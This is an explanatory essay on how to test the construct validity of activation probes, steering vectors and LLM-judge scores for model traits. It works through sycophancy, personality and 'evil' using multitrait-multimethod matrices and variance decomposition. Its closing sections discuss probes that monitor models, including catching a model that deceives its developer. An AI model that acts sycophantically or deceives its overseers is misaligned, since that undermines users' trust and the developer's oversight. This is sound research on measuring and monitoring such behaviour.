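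A more basic problem with calling the five factors the personality of language models is that Contreras found them in the models' descriptions of themselves, which he then showed have little to do with their behavior. The factors may accurately describe how models fill in questionnaires. To find the dimensions of their behavior, he would have to run the factor analysis on the rated answers, ideally with many more than 20 prompts.

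### A Big Five vector that a description can override

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, looked for the Big Five traits in activations instead. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and briefly explain each answer. When playing the gangster Tony Soprano, the model disagreed that it felt little concern for others, citing loyalty to family and friends, but it strongly agreed when playing the media tycoon Logan Roy.

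The researchers then put the explanations into prompts, recorded the activations, and used linear regression to find a direction for each trait that predicted its score. The five directions were nearly perpendicular. They also separated adjectives at opposite ends of each trait, even though the regression hadn't used those adjectives, so the directions captured more than the wording of the questionnaire.

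In the steering test, the model chose five statements that described it from a list of ten, half extraverted and half introverted. Steering with the best extraversion vector moved its choices steadily from one kind to the other. When Frising and Balcells added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, steering no longer had any effect, and the model chose extraverted statements at every strength, even when steered towards introversion. Steering also made little visible difference to open-ended answers, though the researchers inspected these without scoring them.

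Part of the weakness may come from adding the vector only at the last token of the prompt, while the usual recipe adds it at every token as the model writes. A description several sentences long therefore had many more chances than the vector to influence the answer. Feng and colleagues' Big Five vectors did better than prompting on a personality benchmark, which suggests that such vectors aren't always this weak.

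Even a perfect version of this probe might not measure the model's own personality. Llama provided the characters' scores, their descriptions and the activations, so the directions capture what Llama associates with an extraverted character. They are useful for checking which character a model is playing, but they don't establish whether the model has a stable level of extraversion when it isn't playing anyone. One description took over easily, which gives some reason to doubt that it does.

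### Who names the factors?

Bottom-up methods still depend on the researcher's choice of words, but at a different stage. Factor analysis can only group the items that someone wrote, and Contreras started from 12 tendencies already discussed in the research literature. He also had to decide how many factors to keep. A standard statistical rule suggested 19, but he chose five, partly because they were easier to interpret. The five factors held up well when he split the data or left out most developers' models, though the verbosity factor changed a lot without OpenAI's.

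*The Assistant Axis* combines the two approaches by applying principal component analysis to its vectors for named traits, which finds the directions along which those vectors differ most. These directions depend on which traits are listed. Suppose that warmth and honesty are perpendicular directions of equal importance in a model. If the list had nine words for warm, nine for cold, one for honest and one for dishonest, the first component would be pure warmth and would account for 90% of the variance. With the numbers reversed, it would be pure honesty, though the model would be the same.

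Sparse autoencoders depend less on a list of traits, because they learn their features from text without trait labels. They can reveal causes that nobody would have included in a definition of evil, such as satire. But Wang and colleagues still used a definition of misalignment to decide which of the 2.1 million features mattered. Vetter and colleagues chose features by reading short descriptions, some written by GPT-5-mini, and prioritized features whose descriptions mentioned things like manipulation or mockery.

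Researchers then have to name the feature they found. Wang and colleagues describe their main feature in two ways, as toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships, and as a simulated character with consistent traits. If the first description is right, the feature should respond to an abusive comment from an ordinary person. If the second is right, it should respond to a soft-spoken villain who never insults anyone. Researchers can at least check which is right, because renaming the feature doesn't change it, whereas changing a trait's description produces a new trait vector.

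## How can a probe's construct validity be tested?

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed a way to validate a psychological test without knowing anyone's true score. Researchers write down what the construct should cause and what should and shouldn't change it, then check whether the test scores fit these expectations. Cronbach and Meehl called the set of expected relationships a nomological network.

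For a sycophancy probe, the predictions might be:

- The score rises when the user states an opinion, and rises less when the same opinion comes from a textbook.
- The score doesn't rise just because the model becomes more polite.
- Models with high scores drop correct answers more often when users object.
- Training a model on users' approval raises its score.

If a prediction fails, the probe may not measure sycophancy, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a poor test. The last prediction is the easiest to give up, because Yang and colleagues' models were nearly as sycophantic before any preference training as after it. Failing the second prediction is much stronger evidence against the probe, because no common definition counts politeness without deference as sycophancy.

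### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

A nomological network doesn't come with a procedure. Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* gives this as part of the reason Campbell and Fiske developed a more practical method in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and correlate every pair of scores. The scores show convergent validity if different methods give similar results for the same trait, and discriminant validity if scores for different traits don't correlate merely because they come from the same method.

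Suppose a researcher collects 400 answers from one model and scores each answer for sycophancy and politeness, once from the model's activations and once with a judge model. Suppose also that the two traits themselves have a correlation of 0.25 in these answers.

Suppose that 64% of the variance in each score comes from the trait, 16% from the method and 20% from noise, and that the two traits correlate at 0.25. The method's share comes from anything that raises both activation scores, or both judge scores, regardless of the trait. Two scores that share only a trait then correlate at 0.64. Two that share only a method correlate at 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.32, and two that share neither correlate at 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.16. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the correlation of each score with a repeat of itself.

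| Probe passes | Sycophancy, activation | Politeness, activation | Sycophancy, judge | Politeness, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, activation | (0.80) | | | |
| Politeness, activation | 0.32 | (0.80) | | |
| Sycophancy, judge | 0.64 | 0.16 | (0.80) | |
| Politeness, judge | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.32 | (0.80) |

The two sycophancy scores agree with each other much better than either agrees with any politeness score, which is what a valid probe should produce. If we swap the shares, so that the trait accounts for 16% of the variance and the method for 64%, we get this:

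| Shared method | Sycophancy, activation | Politeness, activation | Sycophancy, judge | Politeness, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, activation | (0.80) | | | |
| Politeness, activation | 0.68 | (0.80) | | |
| Sycophancy, judge | 0.16 | 0.04 | (0.80) | |
| Politeness, judge | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.68 | (0.80) |

Now the sycophancy vector mostly agrees with the politeness vector. Both vectors might partly measure the model's distance from its default assistant character, for example, while the judge might give high marks on both scales to any answer that sounds warm. The reliabilities are the same as before, so they don't reveal the problem. A significance test of the agreement between the probe and the judge wouldn't reveal it either, because with 400 answers even a correlation of 0.16 is significant.

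The matrix can mislead if its methods aren't independent. A judge model usually filters the answers used to compute the vector. If the same judge also supplies the second method, its mistakes count as agreement about the trait. Human labels, or a count of how often the model being tested abandons a correct answer, would be a better second method.

The sample of answers also affects the result. If nearly all the sycophantic answers are polite, sycophancy and politeness might correlate at 0.9 instead of 0.25. With the shares from the first table, the two activation scores would then correlate at 0.74, above the 0.64 between the two sycophancy scores, and the same probe would fail the test. The researcher would need to add polite corrections and rude agreement to the sample to find out whether the probe can tell the two traits apart.

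### Real matrices

Researchers have rarely applied a full multitrait-multimethod matrix to language models. In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) sort nine existing metrics into what they call one, but each way of perturbing the model appears under only one trait. We can't tell how much a method affects the scores unless we use it to measure several traits.

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports a matrix of correlations for two methods of extracting psychological profiles from text. When both methods measured the same trait, their results had an average correlation of only 0.06. Correlations between different traits were similarly low, which the paper interprets as a sign that both methods keep distinct constructs separate. But two random number generators would also produce low correlations, so this evidence of discriminant validity means little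 unless the methods also show convergent validity by agreeing on the same trait.

Contreras's study of 25 models comes closer to testing trait scores, because it measures five traits by self-report, human ratings and ratings by judge models. The self-report scales had excellent internal consistency (at least 0.93) but hardly matched people's ratings. On responsiveness, self-reports correlated 0.53 with the judge models' ratings and 0.18 with people's. Anyone who validated the questionnaire against judge models alone would have thought this scale worked. The difference between the two correlations is only suggestive (p = 0.04, uncorrected for multiple tests), but language models may well share some ideas about what a responsive assistant is like, whether they are describing themselves or judging others.

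The largest application so far, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. It then checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models similarly. Benchmarks for reasoning and knowledge did, but their rankings agreed about as well across the two concepts as within each. Benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often disagreed with others meant to measure the same thing.

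A shared scoring format explained a lot of the agreement between benchmarks. Desai and colleagues estimated how much sharing a format and sharing a concept each added to the correlation between two benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension or refusal. When they grouped the benchmarks into three formats, the coefficients were 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they used only two groups, benchmarks scored by a judge model and all others, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept.

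These coefficients may exaggerate the effect of format. If most refusal benchmarks use a judge and most reasoning benchmarks don't, then benchmarks that share a format nearly always share a concept too, and the regression can't separate the two effects well. SGBench-mcq, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark, is more persuasive evidence that format matters, because it grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the judge-scored refusal benchmarks.

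Desai and colleagues also tested whether individual benchmarks had the wrong label. One question in BBQ, a popular test of social bias, gives only the fact that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. The average correlation of BBQ accuracy was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). The same test did support the label of OR-Bench, a benchmark of excessive refusals.

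Replacing one safety benchmark with another is risky when the two agree only weakly. But as Desai and colleagues point out, weak agreement doesn't show that the benchmarks are bad, because "bias" may cover several unrelated things.

### A related trait as the control

Discriminant validity takes less work to test for steering vectors. The test compares a vector's effect with that of a vector for a different trait. Suppose that a "sycophancy" vector raises a judge's sycophancy score by 12 points, a "politeness" vector raises it by 11, and a random vector doesn't raise it at all. Only one point of the sycophancy vector's effect is then specific to sycophancy, though a comparison with the random vector alone would suggest that all 12 are.

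Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, call this a competing-target test. They built vectors for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Each vector came from the contrast between an instruction to apply the framework and a neutral instruction. A judge model then scored every answer from 0 to 1 for its use of each framework, and they computed

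specificity = score for the target under its own vector − score for the target under the rival's vector

In three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, instructions to use one ethical framework raised its score and lowered the other's, but the vectors moved both scores alike. In every version of the main experiment, the vectors' average specificity was reliably below 1/12, the smallest difference Xu and Sun count as useful. The two vectors sometimes produced word-for-word identical answers. Most of each vector seems to have encoded a general request to apply some ethical framework, and the part that distinguished the frameworks made up only 5% to 8% of its squared length.

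The main experiment used fairly weak steering, and on the held-out situations no vector raised its own framework's score enough to count as useful. Two weak effects are bound to be similar, but much stronger steering also moved both scores in the same direction, so a shared component is the better explanation. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built in the same way, did move the model towards their own tones, so vectors of this kind can pass the test.

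If the judge can't distinguish sycophancy from politeness, even a good vector will look unspecific. The researcher therefore first needs to prompt the model to be sycophantic, and separately to be polite, and check that the two prompts change the judge's sycophancy and politeness scores differently.

Someone who only wants to read a trait can use an even simpler test. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) tests whether a score predicts the wrong outcome as accurately as the right one. A sycophancy score should be better at predicting whether a model will abandon a correct answer than whether it will thank the user.

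### How much of a score is due to wording?

The matrix treats "the judge score" as one method, but a judge with a different rubric is in effect a different instrument. To find out how much the wording matters, researchers can write several definitions, apply every one to the same models and the same items, and divide the variance of the scores into parts. This approach is called generalizability theory, and it comes from educational testing. A simple version has four parts:

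- **Model.** Some models score higher than others under every wording.
- **Wording.** Some wordings give every model a higher score.
- **Model by wording.** A wording raises some models' scores more than others'.
- **Residual.** This is everything else, including noise and differences between items.

For ranking models, the reliability of the average score is

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model by wording)/w + V(residual)/(w × n)]

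where V is a variance, w is the number of wordings and n is the number of items scored under each wording. Suppose the variance is 4 between models, 2 for model by wording and 4 for the residual, with 20 items. One wording gives

4 / (4 + 2 + 0.2) = 0.65

and five wordings give

4 / (4 + 0.4 + 0.04) = 0.90

Adding items to a single wording would hardly help. Even with infinitely many items, the reliability would be 4/6, or 0.67. Five wordings with four items each would take the same 20 scores per model as the original test but raise the reliability to 0.87.

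The calculation assumes that the residual is independent noise each time an item is scored. If some of it comes from particular items suiting particular models, scoring the same 20 items under more wordings won't average that part out. In the worst case, the reliability with five wordings and 20 items would be 0.87 instead of 0.90.

An analysis of variance gives the variance estimates. With five wordings and 20 items, the mean squares might be 444 for models, 44 for model by wording and 4 for the residual. The residual variance is then 4, the model-by-wording variance is (44 − 4)/20 = 2, and the variance between models is (444 − 44)/(5 × 20) = 4.

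Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied the same algebra to the choice of judge model, using 350,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, no number of items could raise the reliability of a single judge's scores above 0.80, even when all the candidate judges were current models. With a wider set of judges, including a deliberately weak one, the ceiling was 0.60. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the ceiling to 0.99, but an answer then won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first. Pairwise comparison might also help with trait scores, if researchers show each pair in both orders.

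### Rankings and absolute scores

The wording's own variance doesn't appear in the reliability formula, because a wording that gives every model 10 extra points leaves the ranking unchanged. It matters for absolute claims, such as "this model scores 60 for evil", and for any monitor that raises an alarm above a fixed threshold. If the wording variance in the example is 3, the reliability of an absolute score is

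4 / (4 + 3 + 2 + 0.2) = 0.43

with one wording and 0.79 with five, compared with 0.65 and 0.90 for rankings.

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) found that averaging the scores of seven judge models gave reliable rankings for most of 13 constructs but reliable score levels for fewer than half. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that differences in judges' overall severity made up more than 94% of the variance in MT-Bench scores at the default settings.

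Wording alone sometimes matters much less than the choice of judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges classify 141 answers as safe or unsafe under five phrasings of the prompt. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and phrasing by itself accounted for less than 0.5%. A further 12.4% arose because the phrasing affected some judges more than others. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which compared three prompting strategies, also argues that prompts contribute little variance relative to other sources.

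These findings are compatible with the 70.6% of variance that Natarajan and colleagues attributed to the instruction pair. Messing kept the rubric the same and varied only the phrasing around it, whereas Natarajan and colleagues' pairs asked for different things.

Messing's restriction also implies that researchers should average scores over paraphrases of one definition, but not across different definitions. If five phrasings mean the same thing, the differences between their scores are noise. But if one definition of evil requires hatred and another includes indifference, a model can correctly score low on the first and high on the second, and an average of the two is hard to interpret. A better design has a few rival definitions with several paraphrases of each, so that researchers can report a separate average for each definition.

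Averaging also can't correct a mistake that all the wordings share. Suppose the variance of 4 between models is made up of 1 from malice and 3 from rudeness, and the two are unrelated. The score's correlation with malice is then √(1/6.2), or 0.40, with one wording and 0.47 with five, and it can't exceed 0.50 with any number of wordings. The reliability meanwhile rises from 0.65 towards 1. An audit of essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), found the same problem with repeated scoring by one judge and concluded that "replication sharpens a biased estimate".

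### One judge and one prompt

Many evaluations use a single judge with a single prompt, so no statistic can recover the effect of phrasing. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrated this with short science answers whose correct grades were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 answers against ten-item checklists and got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers, did not reveal the judge's errors, because it was almost the same for the judge's verdicts (0.5223) as for the correct ones (0.5231).

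Interpreting 0.52 as the judge's reliability would therefore mean giving a perfect judge the same low rating. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 depends on both the answers and the judge, and because the phrasing never varied, the effect of phrasing cannot be separated from the other components.

A judge that always gives the same score to the same prompt has perfect test-retest reliability, even if a trivial rewording would change the score. Zhu proposes scoring 210 answers under three paraphrases of the instruction, with the checklist unchanged. In simulations of a judge whose scores never varied under a fixed prompt, this design gave an average reliability of 0.865 for a single phrasing, whereas repeating the same prompt would have given 1.

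Three paraphrases are too few for a precise answer. Individual simulated studies gave reliabilities from 0.667 to 0.988, even after excluding the most extreme tenth. If other noise is small, the standard error of the estimated wording variance with w wordings is roughly √(2/(w − 1)) times the variance, or 100% of it with three wordings and 50% with nine. The model-by-wording variance is easier to estimate because each additional model adds information about it. Zhu simulated the proposed design but did not run it with a real judge.

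*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* offers a way to see what a rewording changes. It assumes that each answer has a quality θ, and that the chance of a score of at least k is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

Each version of the prompt has its own α and its own β for each k. If a paraphrase raises every β, it makes the judge stricter, which researchers can correct for. Lowering α makes the judge worse at telling good answers from bad ones, and adjusting the scores can't restore the lost information.

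Under the method, a reliability below 0.7 is a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. Zhu objects that reliability depends on the answers as well as the judge. In the wording example, reliability likewise depends on the models being compared. If the variance between them were 1 instead of 4, the reliability with one wording would fall from 0.65 to 0.31, although the wording would cause just as much error. It is therefore better to report the variances alongside the reliability.

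### A practical sequence for a new probe

Suppose a team wants to use a sycophancy probe to compare successive versions of a model. The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, except for the last.

**The team can state what the trait includes and excludes.** For example, it might define sycophancy as abandoning or withholding a correct answer because the user prefers another, and exclude praise, warmth and mistakes the model would have made anyway. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends this step in its checklist for benchmark designers, along with measuring any sub-components separately. Stating the definition takes little time and exposes disagreements that would otherwise stay hidden in a prompt. However, a team that uses this example definition can't make claims about flattery.

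**Writing rival definitions** catches conclusions that hold under only one reasonable definition. One alternative might include praise, and another might require that the model knew the right answer. With three definitions, five paraphrases of each, ten models and 20 questions, a judge has to score 200 answers 15 times, or 3,000 scores. Activation probes take more computation because each wording needs a new vector in each model. At the usual 200 answers per vector, those 150 vectors would take 30,000 answers.

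A probe can be tested on examples that separate the trait from features that often accompany it, such as polite corrections, rude agreement, and false claims that come from a document instead of the user. These examples show whether the probe has learned politeness, agreement or falsehood rather than the trait itself. They require skilled writing and independent labels.

**Different people or models can write the prompts and the rubric**, all working from the agreed definition without seeing one another's drafts. This catches one writer's quirks and makes a circular test less likely, but it won't catch an error in the definition itself. Scores will probably be lower than if one model had written everything. Using several models from one company provides less protection than it seems, because Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from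 the same family.

**Freezing the probe before comparing conditions** means fixing its wording, layer, threshold, judge version and planned analysis. This keeps changes in the probe from being mistaken for changes in the model, and stops the team from choosing whichever wording gives the best result. Messing cites a re-evaluation by Baumann and colleagues in which someone free to choose the model and prompt could reverse the sign of 68% of statistically significant effects. If the team finds a flaw after freezing the probe, it has to continue with the flaw or start again on new data.

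A sycophancy probe should work on answers that the model wrote without being told to be sycophantic. Testing it on such answers exposes probes that detect the instruction. This takes a lot of labeling when the trait is rare. If 1% of answers are sycophantic, people have to label about 5,000 to find 50 sycophantic ones. A probe that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag about 293 answers, of which only 45 would be sycophantic. On a test set that was half sycophantic, about 95% of the answers flagged by the same probe would be sycophantic.

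**The team can report the spread across wordings.** In the worked example, the standard error of a model's score is 0.45 if the team counts only the variation among the 20 items. It rises to 1.48 with the model-by-wording variance included, and to 2.28 for an absolute score. Two models would have to differ by about 4.1 points with one wording, or 1.8 with five, to be distinguishable at the usual 95% level. Reporting this takes almost no extra work once the scores exist, but some of the team's findings may no longer hold.

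Not every combination of phrasing, judge and repetition needs testing. In Messing's safety example, using three phrasings and three judges reduced the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single phrasing and judge. Testing every combination of five phrasings, three judges and eight repetitions reduced it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost. A small pilot can show which source of variance is worth spending money on.

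### Are these standards too demanding?

Many researchers now argue that AI evaluation needs this kind of evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists five position papers that do so, including one by Salaudeen and colleagues. Wallach, Desai and colleagues make the most detailed case in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025). They think researchers too often go straight from a vague concept to a dataset or classifier, and should first write an explicit definition that connects the concept to things people can observe.

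The main benefit is that people who can't read the code can still object to the definition. In the paper's running example, a team measures text that demeans social groups by counting patterns such as comparing people to animals. Someone with relevant experience might point out that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational". Checking how accurately a classifier counts the listed patterns would not reveal that omission.

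Current practice falls well short of this. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78.2% had a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions concerned terms without an agreed meaning. Only 53.4% had any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Pairs of reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but better coding is unlikely to change the overall conclusion.

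*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) says that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading, and guilty of overselling claims". "Misleading" is often fair, but "useless" is too strong, because a score can predict something valuable before anyone knows what it measures.

It may be impractical for a company to run a psychology study for every probe and every new model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) extracted 730 recommended practices from 52 studies, and even if many overlap, nobody can follow them all. Desai and colleagues' analysis took about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors. A company might replace a model before it has fully validated the probe that monitors it.

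Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations either, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. This could mean that their standard is unrealistic, but it could equally be a warning about what happens when a field uses the term "construct validity" without testing for it.

Wallach and colleagues answer several versions of the objection. Some people say that current evaluations "kind of work", but Wallach and colleagues reply that this isn't enough now that so many people rely on the systems. They also argue that people who already think about their assumptions shouldn't need much longer to write them down. They concede that changing the field will take a lot of work. These replies are stronger for writing a definition, which takes little work, than for more demanding steps such as collecting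 independent labels.

Sharing data would reduce the work of testing validity. Desai and colleagues released their models' answers and scores, so the designer of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and reuse the released data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that such releases should be standard. Shared answers and scores help less with activation probes, because researchers also need access to the model's activations.

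Standards can also be adjusted to suit the study. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy their whole checklist, but they suggest that designers explain any item they skip. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades studies as reasonable, to be treated with caution, or insufficient. To earn the top grade for construct validity, a study must separate its target from related constructs, such as strategic deception from sycophancy. But a study of something new can earn that grade without agreement from other measures, if its authors acknowledge that this evidence is missing.

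How much evidence a monitor needs depends on whether anyone can check its results directly. If it is meant to find answers that users will complain about, the company can compare its scores with the complaints. Cronbach and Meehl call this criterion-oriented validation, and it doesn't require agreement about what sycophancy is. Even a vector that mixes malice with rudeness can be useful for monitoring if someone reads the answers it flags.

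Construct validity matters much more when there is no independent check on the probe's results. A company that wants to catch a model deceiving it in a way nobody has yet detected has no confirmed cases to compare with the probe's scores. A company that uses a low "evil" score as evidence that a model is safe to release also lacks a check, because nobody reads the answers the probe didn't flag. For these uses, a team should test the probe with separating examples, natural behavior and a second method, even if it has to monitor fewer traits.
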